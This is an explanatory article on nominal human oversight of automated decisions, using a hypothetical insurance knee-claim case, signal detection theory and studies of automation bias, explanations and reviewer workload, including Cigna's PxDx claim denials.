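# Nominal human oversight: when people consulted about automated decisions cannot exercise judgment

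## What it means to consult a person in name only

Nominal human oversight occurs when an organisation asks a person about an automated decision but their answer could hardly change it. It can arise wherever organisations use software to make decisions about people, for instance in insurance, lending, hiring, welfare and medicine. Often an employee approves the software's output, or the patient, applicant or student receives a notice and may object. Governments commonly require this kind of human involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, cites a 2022 review by the scholar Ben Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that many of these policies assume people can reliably check automated decisions, although the evidence indicates they cannot.

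In a hypothetical case, a patient has surgery on the left knee in March and on the right knee in May. The insurer's software wrongly flags the second bill as a duplicate and recommends denying it. A claims clerk sees a claim number, the code for "duplicate" and an "approve" button, and presses the button. The patient gets a letter with the decision and a line about the right to appeal. The insurer can now truthfully report that an employee approved the denial and that the patient had a chance to contest it. An outsider can't tell from either fact whether anybody could have stopped the mistake.

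### The reviewer and the affected person

The insurer's software is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score, ranking or recommendation that someone uses to make one. The clerk is a reviewer, a person inside the organisation whose job is to check or approve the output. The patient is the affected person, whom the decision is about. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) identify much the same three roles in automated decisions: the machine, the human who settles the case and the affected party. They add that one person can fill both human roles. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes tried to override the flight software, and their own lives depended on the result.

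Usually, though, these are different people with different problems. The clerk works inside the company and acts on the claim, one of many, before the denial takes effect, while the patient acts afterwards and from outside. In this case the patient also knows that there were two operations, which would settle the matter, but the clerk, who might have acted on that fact, does not.

Most discussion of oversight concerns the person reviewing the decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that writers rarely describe the people subject to a decision as being "in the loop". Crick argues that a system with monitoring and override should also give these people notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision and redress, since patients can hardly dispute the role of software they don't know was used. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging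 AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, warned that people lack transparency about AI in decisions and effective ways to challenge the results.

A "human in the loop" is a person who must act, for instance by approving, before an automated output takes effect. Scholars disagree about whether that person must also have any real influence. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues require some meaningful discretion over particular cases. Crootof, Kaminski and Price deliberately omit this requirement in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), because lawmakers regularly place people in automated processes without making sure that they can do what they are there for. The broader definition is better for studying nominal consultation, because the stricter one excludes people who must act but have no real influence, and those are the people such a study is about.

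### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human *on* the loop by the person's causal role. A human in the loop is a "gate" because the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a "switch" because the process runs to its end by default, but the person can step in to stop or alter it. The knee claim has a gate, since no denial goes out until the clerk approves it. If the insurer instead gave the clerk 24 hours to veto each denial before it took effect, the clerk's screen might look almost the same, but inaction would produce a denial instead of no decision. The patient's right of appeal resembles a switch too, because the denial stands unless the patient acts.

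A gate has complete causal power in one sense, because the insurer never denies a claim unless the clerk presses the button. But a clerk who presses it whatever appears on the screen contributes no judgement, and Baum and Laux say that such a person is in the loop without being an overseer. They reserve "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the process and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A switch with those capacities may protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

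A reviewer who has never overridden an automated system may still be doing the job well, provided that they watch attentively and would have stopped a defective output. They may have had no reason to intervene.

Sometimes the same employee has to both clear individual decisions and oversee the process. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, since someone who keeps a process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. As one remedy, they suggest having a separate person, higher up or elsewhere in the organisation, review patterns across many decisions.

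### What the human is there to do

Whether the clerk is failing depends partly on the purpose of the clerk's role. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of purpose that a human role may serve, and one person may serve several at once. The table applies their list to the knee claim.

| Purpose | What the person contributes | The claims clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Catches factual errors, fits a general rule to an unusual case, or counters bias | Fails: nothing on the screen shows two operations |
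| Resilience | Takes over when the system breaks down | Fails, unless the clerk can still assess claims by hand |
| Justification | Gives reasons that the affected person can accept or dispute | Fails: the clerk has only a code |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as a person and not as a data record | Doubtful: clerk and patient never meet |
| Accountability | Carries legal or moral responsibility | Works for the insurer, which has a name on file |
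| Stand-in | Signals that somebody has done something about automation | Works |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Works, by a few seconds a claim |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | Works for the clerk |
| Interface | Carries information between the system and the public | Does not arise: the patient gets a letter |

The powers a person needs depend on why that person is involved. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but does not need the power to change it. Someone who is there to absorb blame, whom M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", needs no power at all.

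Problems arise when an organisation says a person serves one purpose but equips them for another. An insurer would present the clerk to the public as a check on errors, but equip the clerk only to be a stand-in or a liability sponge. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar mismatch among professionals, who may defend their jobs by arguing that only they can catch the machine's mistakes. That may be true, but it needs evidence, and if accuracy is the real concern, a better algorithm might work just as well.

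Even a reviewer who corrects some errors may leave many others in place. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, at first without any human involvement in some cases. According to figures that Crootof and colleagues cite, an audit later found that 93 per cent of the determinations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The figures do not establish that the two groups of cases were alike, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the reviewers. Still, the presence of a reviewer does not justify a process in which more than two in five accusations are false.

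### A test for nominal consultation

Correction is usually the purpose of consultation that matters most to the person a decision is about. This suggests testing whether the consulted person's answer could have changed the outcome, given what they know and are allowed to do. If it could hardly have done so, the consultation is nominal.

"Answer" here has to mean the content of what the person says or chooses. Otherwise every approval step would count as real consultation, since withholding the click always blocks the output. If a clerk would press "approve" whether the denial of a claim was right or wrong, the approval carries no information about the claim.

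Fixing the knee case one problem at a time shows the conditions for passing. The clerk first needs *information*, which here means the surgeon's notes for both operations. The clerk also needs the *competence* to read surgical notes and the *time* to do so, because even a competent clerk with eight seconds per claim will not open the file. A clerk who spots the error still lacks *authority* if company rules reserve reversals for a manager who never looks at them. If the only other button sends the claim back to the same software, which will produce the same output again, there is no *available alternative*. Even with everything else in place, a *penalty for disagreeing* may keep the clerk quiet if each objection counts against the clerk's performance rating.

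These conditions work as a chain. Leaving aside lucky objections, the chance that a reviewer reverses a given wrong output is:

P(reversal) = P(sees the relevant fact) × P(recognises the error, having seen it) × P(objects, having recognised it) × P(the objection takes effect, once made)

The first term depends on information, the second mostly on competence and time, the third on penalties, and the last on authority and alternatives. If each term were 80 per cent, for example, the reviewer would stop about 41 of every 100 wrong denials. If any term is zero, the product is zero, so an insurer gains nothing by training clerks who aren't allowed to reverse decisions.

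The same conditions apply to the patient, and a right to appeal meets at most one of them. The letter must give the actual reason for the denial in terms the patient can understand. The patient needs time to gather the hospital records before the deadline, and someone with the power to reverse the denial must read them. The patient also needs a tolerable way to manage in the meantime, and no reason to fear that complaining will lead to worse treatment.

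Others have reached similar lists from different starting points. Crootof and colleagues hold that one might legitimately hold a human responsible for a final decision if that human had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. Their question was about blame, but the overlap is natural because it seems unfair to blame someone for an outcome they could not have changed. Crick, drawing on engineering, adds organisational rules that permit intervention. The UK committee asked for a reviewer independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Laws that refer to "meaningful human involvement" rest on a similar idea, though each defines it somewhat differently. These lists cannot show how often working reviewers meet the conditions. Züger (2025), writing about automated credit lending, observes that work on the subject is seldom based on a close empirical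 understanding of what people in the loop face.

### Tracking and tracing

The test examines one person's part in one decision, while a well-known philosophical account covers the whole system. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) started from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people worried about a "responsibility gap". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines this gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, and notes that the phrase "meaningful human control" is now used in many other fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for control, because a person may be able to influence only the less morally important parts of a process, or may have too little information or too few options to influence it at all. They propose two necessary conditions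 for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The insurer's software has the same defect. The reason for refusing duplicate bills is to avoid paying twice for one operation, but the software responds to resemblance between bills. Resemblance usually means that one operation was billed twice, but in the knee case it does not.

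*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and may cause, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Suppose the insurer's engineers know that the software confuses left and right knees, but regard each denial as the clerk's responsibility. The clerk accepts that responsibility but believes the software is reliable. Tracing fails because nobody at the company both understands the software and accepts responsibility for the denials. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose is more than finding a culprit afterwards. Someone who understands the system and feels answerable for it has reason to act before the harm happens.

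A system can meet these conditions without passing the test, and it can also pass the test without meeting them. An insurer might remove the clerk and still keep its software under meaningful control, if the software responded to the right reasons and a manager who understood its limits was accountable for it. Conversely, a clerk who can reverse individual denials may work inside a system that nobody properly understands.

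Human control does not guarantee a decent outcome either, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. Their definition does not specify *whose* reasons the system should track. If executives set the software to refuse expensive claims with little justification, it might track their reasons perfectly. The system would be under full human control, with a clerk to approve decisions and an appeal form, yet the patient would have no means of changing the result. The affected person therefore needs separate attention, however good the control inside the organisation.

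### Being heard when nothing changes

One may object that this treats consultation as a way to get outcomes right, when people also want a hearing for its own sake. Crootof and colleagues report the view that a legal system's legitimacy depends partly on letting people tell their own story. They also distinguish two arguments from dignity. In the strong one, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. In the weaker one, which they find more palatable, a human helps by doing something, such as considering context or letting the affected person contest the decision. Much of the weaker argument still relies on the test, since considering context and allowing a challenge matter largely because they might change the result. The strong argument doesn't rely on it, and neither does the value of receiving an honest reason for a decision that will stand.

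Some evidence suggests that people care who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it, though how the organisation had gathered its data mattered far more. The study measured perceptions, so it gives little support to the claim that a powerless listener helps anyone.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues offer better examples of why appearances matter. When a doctor told a dying patient over a robot's video screen that no treatment remained, the family objected to how the news was delivered, whatever they thought of the medicine. Judges must step aside when they appear partial, even if their rulings would have been the same. But appearances can also mislead, as in their example of a motor-vehicle clerk who must turn away a driver for bringing a digital insurance card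 instead of a paper one. Because a person delivers the refusal, the driver supposes that a good argument might help, and argues with someone who has no authority to bend the rule.

The test therefore does not cover respect, comfort or the acceptance of bad news, and it does not show whether a powerless reviewer is worse than none. An employee who phoned the patient to explain a final denial would fail the test but might still be doing the patient a kindness. The call would become nominal consultation if the employee asked for the patient's side of the story as though it could still change the decision.

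## What a reviewer must see to catch a wrong decision

To be a useful check, a reviewer has to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and how well they can do so depends heavily on what they can see. A claims clerk who approved every denial would miss all the wrong ones, while a clerk who objected to every denial would rescue every patient with a good claim but also make the insurer pay every duplicate bill. Psychologists measure this ability with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators who had to tell aircraft from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

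### Review as signal detection

Suppose a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each case and overrides the system's output whenever that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct denials look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. Together they give the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

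d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. If a reviewer's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for wrong and correct outputs, d' is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A reviewer with a d' of zero can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

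Suppose the insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. A clerk who sees only the software's score cannot tell which denials are wrong, and overrides 5 per cent of the correct and wrong ones alike. This reverses 5 wrong denials and 45 correct ones. A second clerk, who sees the full file, also overrides 5 per cent of the correct denials but catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes d' about 2.17. The insurer still reverses 45 correct denials, but 70 wrongly denied patients get their money instead of 5.

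Then the insurer makes overriding harder, perhaps by requiring a written justification each time. The clerk with the full file can tell correct denials from wrong ones as well as before, but now objects only when very suspicious. If the hit rate drops to 30 per cent and d' stays the same, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.35 per cent. The clerk then reverses 30 wrong denials and 3 correct ones.

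| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Wrong denials overridden (of 100) | Correct denials overridden (of 900) | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 5% | 5% | 0 | 5 | 45 | 5% |
| Full file | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 70 | 45 | 11.5% |
| Full file, overriding costly | 30% | 0.35% | 2.17 | 30 | 3 | 3.3% |

Better information raises d', the reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, whereas pressure and urging mostly move the threshold for overriding. Telling the clerk who sees only scores to be more sceptical would therefore do little good. If that clerk overrode half of all denials, 50 patients with valid claims would be paid, but so would 450 people without valid claims.

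Whether the threshold for overriding a denial is too high depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. If they count equally, the clerk with the full file does about as badly before the change, with 75 mistakes (30 wrong denials left standing and 45 correct ones reversed), as after it, with 73. In general, the clerk should override when the odds that a denial is wrong exceed the ratio of the harm of a wrongful payment to the harm of a wrongful denial. On the model's assumptions, the clerk at first overrides at odds of about 3 to 8, which is right if a wrongful denial is about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Once the change discourages overriding, the clerk waits for odds of about 3.6 to 1, as if a wrongful payment were 3.6 times as bad as a wrongful denial. The insurer has changed how its clerks weigh patients' claims against its own money without having to announce a new policy.

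The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch wrong decisions. The clerk with the full file overrides fewer denials than the score-only clerk, 33 in 1,000 compared with 50, but helps six times as many wrongly denied patients. An organisation can calculate a hit rate only if it knows which outputs were wrong, and it seldom does unless it plants known errors among the real cases.

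### Seeing too little

Prison officials in Catalonia are in a similar position to the score-only clerk. They use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, then confirm or modify its rating. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), the officials disagree with the system 3.2 per cent of the time. Yet only about 18 per cent of the inmates it classes as high-risk reoffend.

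A "high risk" rating doesn't necessarily mean that reoffending is more likely than not, so these figures don't prove that the officials miss errors. But RisCanvi doesn't display its track record, so the officials probably don't know it. They probably cannot give the rating its proper weight without knowing that about four in five people who receive it do not reoffend.

A reviewer may also see everything the system used and still have nothing to check its output against. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. They had nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. For each batch of pupils, they chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were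 equally accurate on average. Some participants had to submit the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them.

The people who could adjust the estimates made them slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the people who had no say. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping, but they were slightly less likely to change estimates with large errors (60 per cent) than the rest (64 per cent). Sele and Chugunova define large errors as the worst quarter. When people did adjust one of these estimates, they also moved it less than they moved the others.

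Treating the large errors as wrong outputs and the rest as correct gives these participants a d' of about −0.1, which is no better than guessing. This is a loose use of the measure, because the "correct" estimates could still be off by 25 points. But the result makes sense because the participants saw the same nine facts the model used, so a pupil's profile that misled the model would probably mislead a person too. Independent evidence means facts that the system did not use, as the surgeon's notes would be in the knee case.

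People chose the model over the human source 66 per cent of the time when they could not adjust its predictions, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to adjust them also made people more confident in the predictions they submitted. The loss of accuracy was small, and experts with information of their own might have done better. Even so, an organisation that adds a reviewer may gain acceptance for its system without improving its accuracy.

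The system may also have already removed the errors that people find easy to catch. Face-recognition software declares a match when the similarity of two photographs exceeds a set level. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers false matches made by four commercial algorithms, mixed with true matches. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's verdict. When the pairs came from a loose setting, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, the volunteers caught over 90 per cent of the false matches. At the strictest setting, where it wrongly matches fewer than one in 100,000, they caught 79 per cent. Their d', a measure of how well they distinguished true matches from false ones, fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Throughout, they also rejected about a third of the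 true matches.

A strict setting filters out pairs of people who look only somewhat alike, so the volunteers saw only pairs who looked nearly identical. The strict setting is still much safer overall. In a million comparisons between different people, a setting of one error in 1,000 yields 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these would miss somewhat under 100. A setting of one in 100,000 yields ten, of which they would miss about two. But as the software improves, reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors, because those that remain tend to be ones that people also miss.

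Those errors are also harder to see with some algorithms than with others. At the strictest setting, the volunteers' d' ranged from 1.06 to 1.44 across the four algorithms, although the algorithms were similarly accurate on their own. A buyer who plans to rely on human review could therefore test which algorithm's mistakes people can spot.

Filtering can also hide errors completely. A recruiter who reviews only a software-generated shortlist might reject an unsuitable applicant on it, but cannot find the good applicants the software rejected, however carefully they review the list.

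Finally, reviewers often never learn how past cases turned out. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback because in many real uses nobody knows right away whether a prediction was correct. Sometimes nobody ever finds out, as when a lender turns down an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The clerk who approves the knee denial hears nothing more unless the patient appeals, and perhaps not even then. Without outcomes, reviewers can't learn which signs go with a wrong output. They also can't learn how often the system errs, which they need to know to set a sensible threshold.

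### Deference to the output

An automated output can also change how a reviewer reads the rest of the file. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. It may arise because people use the output as a shortcut and stop looking for other information. *Anchoring* is the more general tendency to start from the first figure one hears and adjust too little. It could affect even a reviewer who reads the whole file.

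The effect can be large among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after being shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, although all of them had the mammogram in front of them. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 that found a milder form of the problem, with experienced physicians failing to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33 to 48 per cent of cases.

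The radiologists may have been unsure because mammograms are difficult to read, but the 1,339 Greek teachers studied in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) had no such excuse. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher only had to count. The proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

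With the harsh mark, the teachers' own marks were off by about 1.4 points on average when the proposal was attributed to a colleague, and by about 1.6 when it was attributed to AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. With the lenient mark, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers rated AI less favourably than a human colleague and did not defer to it in general, but they seem to have given it credit for being strict. This is bad for the people affected, because harsh errors hurt them most.

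How much reviewers defer to an algorithm may also depend on the person affected. Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of experiments in which lay people used an algorithm's risk score to help predict whether criminal defendants would get into further trouble. Agudo and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, from 2019, participants followed the algorithm more when it gave a black defendant a high risk score or a white defendant a low one. Reviewers who do this apply different thresholds to different people, and an average hit rate would hide the difference.

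Other evidence suggests that people defer too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When a person's answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, the person switched only 34 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the person kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. If keeping one's own answer counts as an override, the hit rate was 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate 66 per cent, which gives a d' of only about 0.4. People rejected most of the wrong advice mainly because they tended to reject advice whether it was right or wrong.

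In most of these studies of deference, people were poor at telling the system's good outputs from its bad ones. The findings conflict on whether people trust machines too much or too little, and the studies differ in where people set the threshold for accepting an output. Berger and colleagues also distinguish the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to take advice.

Reviewers outside the laboratory sometimes have much better evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's assessment when they saw patients. An analysis could not distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that they were not copying its conclusions. One likely reason is that each doctor had the patient in the room. But similar notes can't show whether the doctors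 would have caught a wrong assessment.

### When a trusted system begins to fail

Sometimes the reviewer has to notice that a system that used to work has stopped working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*) with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the advice by hand to be right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture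 of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone, which got nine of ten answers right, so they must have overridden between about 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers. In later blocks they did better than the failing AI but worse than physicians who judged the same sounds unaided. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so the physicians overrode 58 per cent of the wrong answers there and accepted the other 42 per cent.

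Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 37.5 per cent said they had noticed it. A physician can override many individual answers without concluding that the system is broken. Someone who looks at statistics from many cases may be best placed to see that, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the monitoring.

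Half of the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing* technique because it forces people to think the case through. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but it did not. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent of the time for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 physicians in each group, that gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The result also does not support the idea that judging first protects people from a failing system.

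The records of the group that judged first contain a possible explanation. Their unaided accuracy held steady from block to block, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have begun doubting themselves when the AI kept disagreeing with them, which is understandable given that they had heard it was 96 per cent accurate. Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative, and their design has other limits. The AI's decline always came in the same order, and in the last block its total failure coincided with the mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which of the two had the effect.

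### Judging before seeing the output

Earlier results were more encouraging. In another of Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, which Agudo and colleagues also describe, people estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's, then a final one afterward, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's score from the start or never saw it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. According to Agudo and colleagues, people who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion were less likely to follow it, though it still had some effect.

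Agudo and colleagues' own experiments help explain why the results differ. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the rating, 66 per cent got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

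The advantage then mostly disappeared. When the people who had made their own judgment first were shown the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43 per cent gave the right answer, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step. The difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, about 30 per cent of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

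In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong rating. Another 58 gave the right answer, and the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. Those 67 had noticed a conflict between the witnesses and the machine and compromised between the two. An organisation that counted overrides would record 125 here and might conclude that its reviewers were vigilant, although fewer than half of those overrides corrected the mistake.

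A reviewer's first judgement is thus useful, but its benefit can be lost if the same reviewer reconsiders it after seeing the output. The alternative is to record the first judgement and have someone else resolve any disagreement with the output. Agudo and colleagues recommend that an outside auditor or a committee make the final decision in such cases.

Berger and colleagues tested a version of this, which they call a "hybrid confirmation tree", with their ten datasets. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining the answers of people who had judged alone. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person's opinion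 in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

When the AI was wrong, however, the tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice. The tie-breakers, who did not know there had been a disagreement, rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice. The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases and the tie-breakers often confirmed its correct answers. An insurer that adopted the tree could truthfully report better decisions on average while leaving more of its software's wrong denials in place. Whether that is an improvement depends again on how much worse it is to refuse a good claim than to pay a bad one.

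### What explanations add

A system can display its reasons to help reviewers tell good outputs from bad, using highlighted words, a heat map laid over an image, similar past cases or a paragraph of text. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes the hope that the newest systems will help physicians verify a diagnosis by explaining in ordinary language why it seems likely. But an explanation can make any output more convincing, including a wrong one. Under the signal-detection model, an explanation helps to catch errors only if it makes wrong outputs look more suspicious *relative to* correct ones.

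Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch wrong decisions. Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used included explanations, in 16 forms, with over 50,000 further decisions. Overall, adding explanations to advice did not clearly change how well people told correct advice from incorrect or how readily they followed it. Expert dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

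A rise in accuracy does not show that an explanation helped people check the software's decisions. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people could barely identify fake hotel reviews (51 per cent accuracy), while the software identified them well (87 per cent). Anything that gets people to follow the software more often will then improve their scores, whether it is a sound explanation or mere persuasion. They would also follow it more often when it was wrong, so a study of explanations has to report separately how people handle the system's wrong outputs.

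Explanations are most likely to help when they point to something the reviewer can check quickly. According to the medical-education review, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Suppose the clerk's screen gives the reason for the knee denial as "94 per cent similar to an earlier claim". The clerk cannot use this to check the decision, and the precise figure may even be reassuring. If the screen instead gives the reason as "same surgeon and same procedure code as the claim from March", with both sets of notes one click away, the clerk knows which records to compare and can see from the notes that one claim is for the left knee and the other is for the right.

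To help a reviewer catch a wrong decision, an explanation has to describe what actually drove the output. A fluent paragraph the system writes afterwards could cite good reasons that played no part. An accurate explanation can also expose a defect that no single case would reveal. Someone who saw that the classifier for wolves and huskies was relying on snow would have had reason to distrust it even on the photographs it got right.

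Reviewers also need some knowledge of their own. A heat map that highlights part of a mammogram helps a reviewer who knows what a tumour looks like, but it gives anyone else only a reason to believe the machine. And as the Greek teachers showed, reviewers may correct an error only partly even when the evidence against it is complete and easy to read.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. What they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information during the task both significantly changed how well they found errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that systems should show the uncertainty of each output. This could direct a reviewer's attention to the doubtful cases, but it would not have helped with the knee claim if the software was wrong with high confidence.

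Warning reviewers that an AI system can err may also help. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* indicate that such a warning makes people less inclined to adopt the system's bias, though the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The warning is easy to give and might prompt a reviewer to open a file they would otherwise have skipped. But a general warning applies equally to every output. If a clerk sees only scores, it can only make the clerk more willing to override them, and the clerk will then reverse correct denials as readily as wrong ones.

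## Time, workload and the cost of disagreeing

An insurer can let its clerks disagree with the software but make disagreeing so slow, or so risky for them, that they rarely do it. A clerk who could tell from the surgeon's notes that the knee denial is wrong may never open them.

### Seconds per case

Suppose the insurer gives the clerk 400 recommended denials to clear in an eight-hour day. Approving one unread takes eight seconds, while checking it against the medical notes takes four minutes. Without breaks, the clerk can check about 110 denials and must approve the other 290 unread. If each objection also requires a ten-minute form, the clerk loses time for two or three more checks. A clerk who finds ten errors in the morning will check about 26 fewer denials that day. The insurer has capped the share of its denials that anyone can check by setting the length of the queue, even though nobody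 has told the clerk to approve anything.

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described an extreme case at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna accepts the billed test or treatment. If it isn't, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit a batch of 50 denials.

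One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At three minutes each it would have taken about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

The savings depended on the doctors not reading the files. According to former executives, an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denied claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

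Approving claims in batches also limits what an approval can mean. If one denial in ten were wrong, only about one in 200 batches of 50 denials would contain no errors, so a doctor who knew the error rate could not sincerely approve a batch as entirely correct. Even if only one denial in 100 were wrong, about 40 per cent of batches would contain a mistake.

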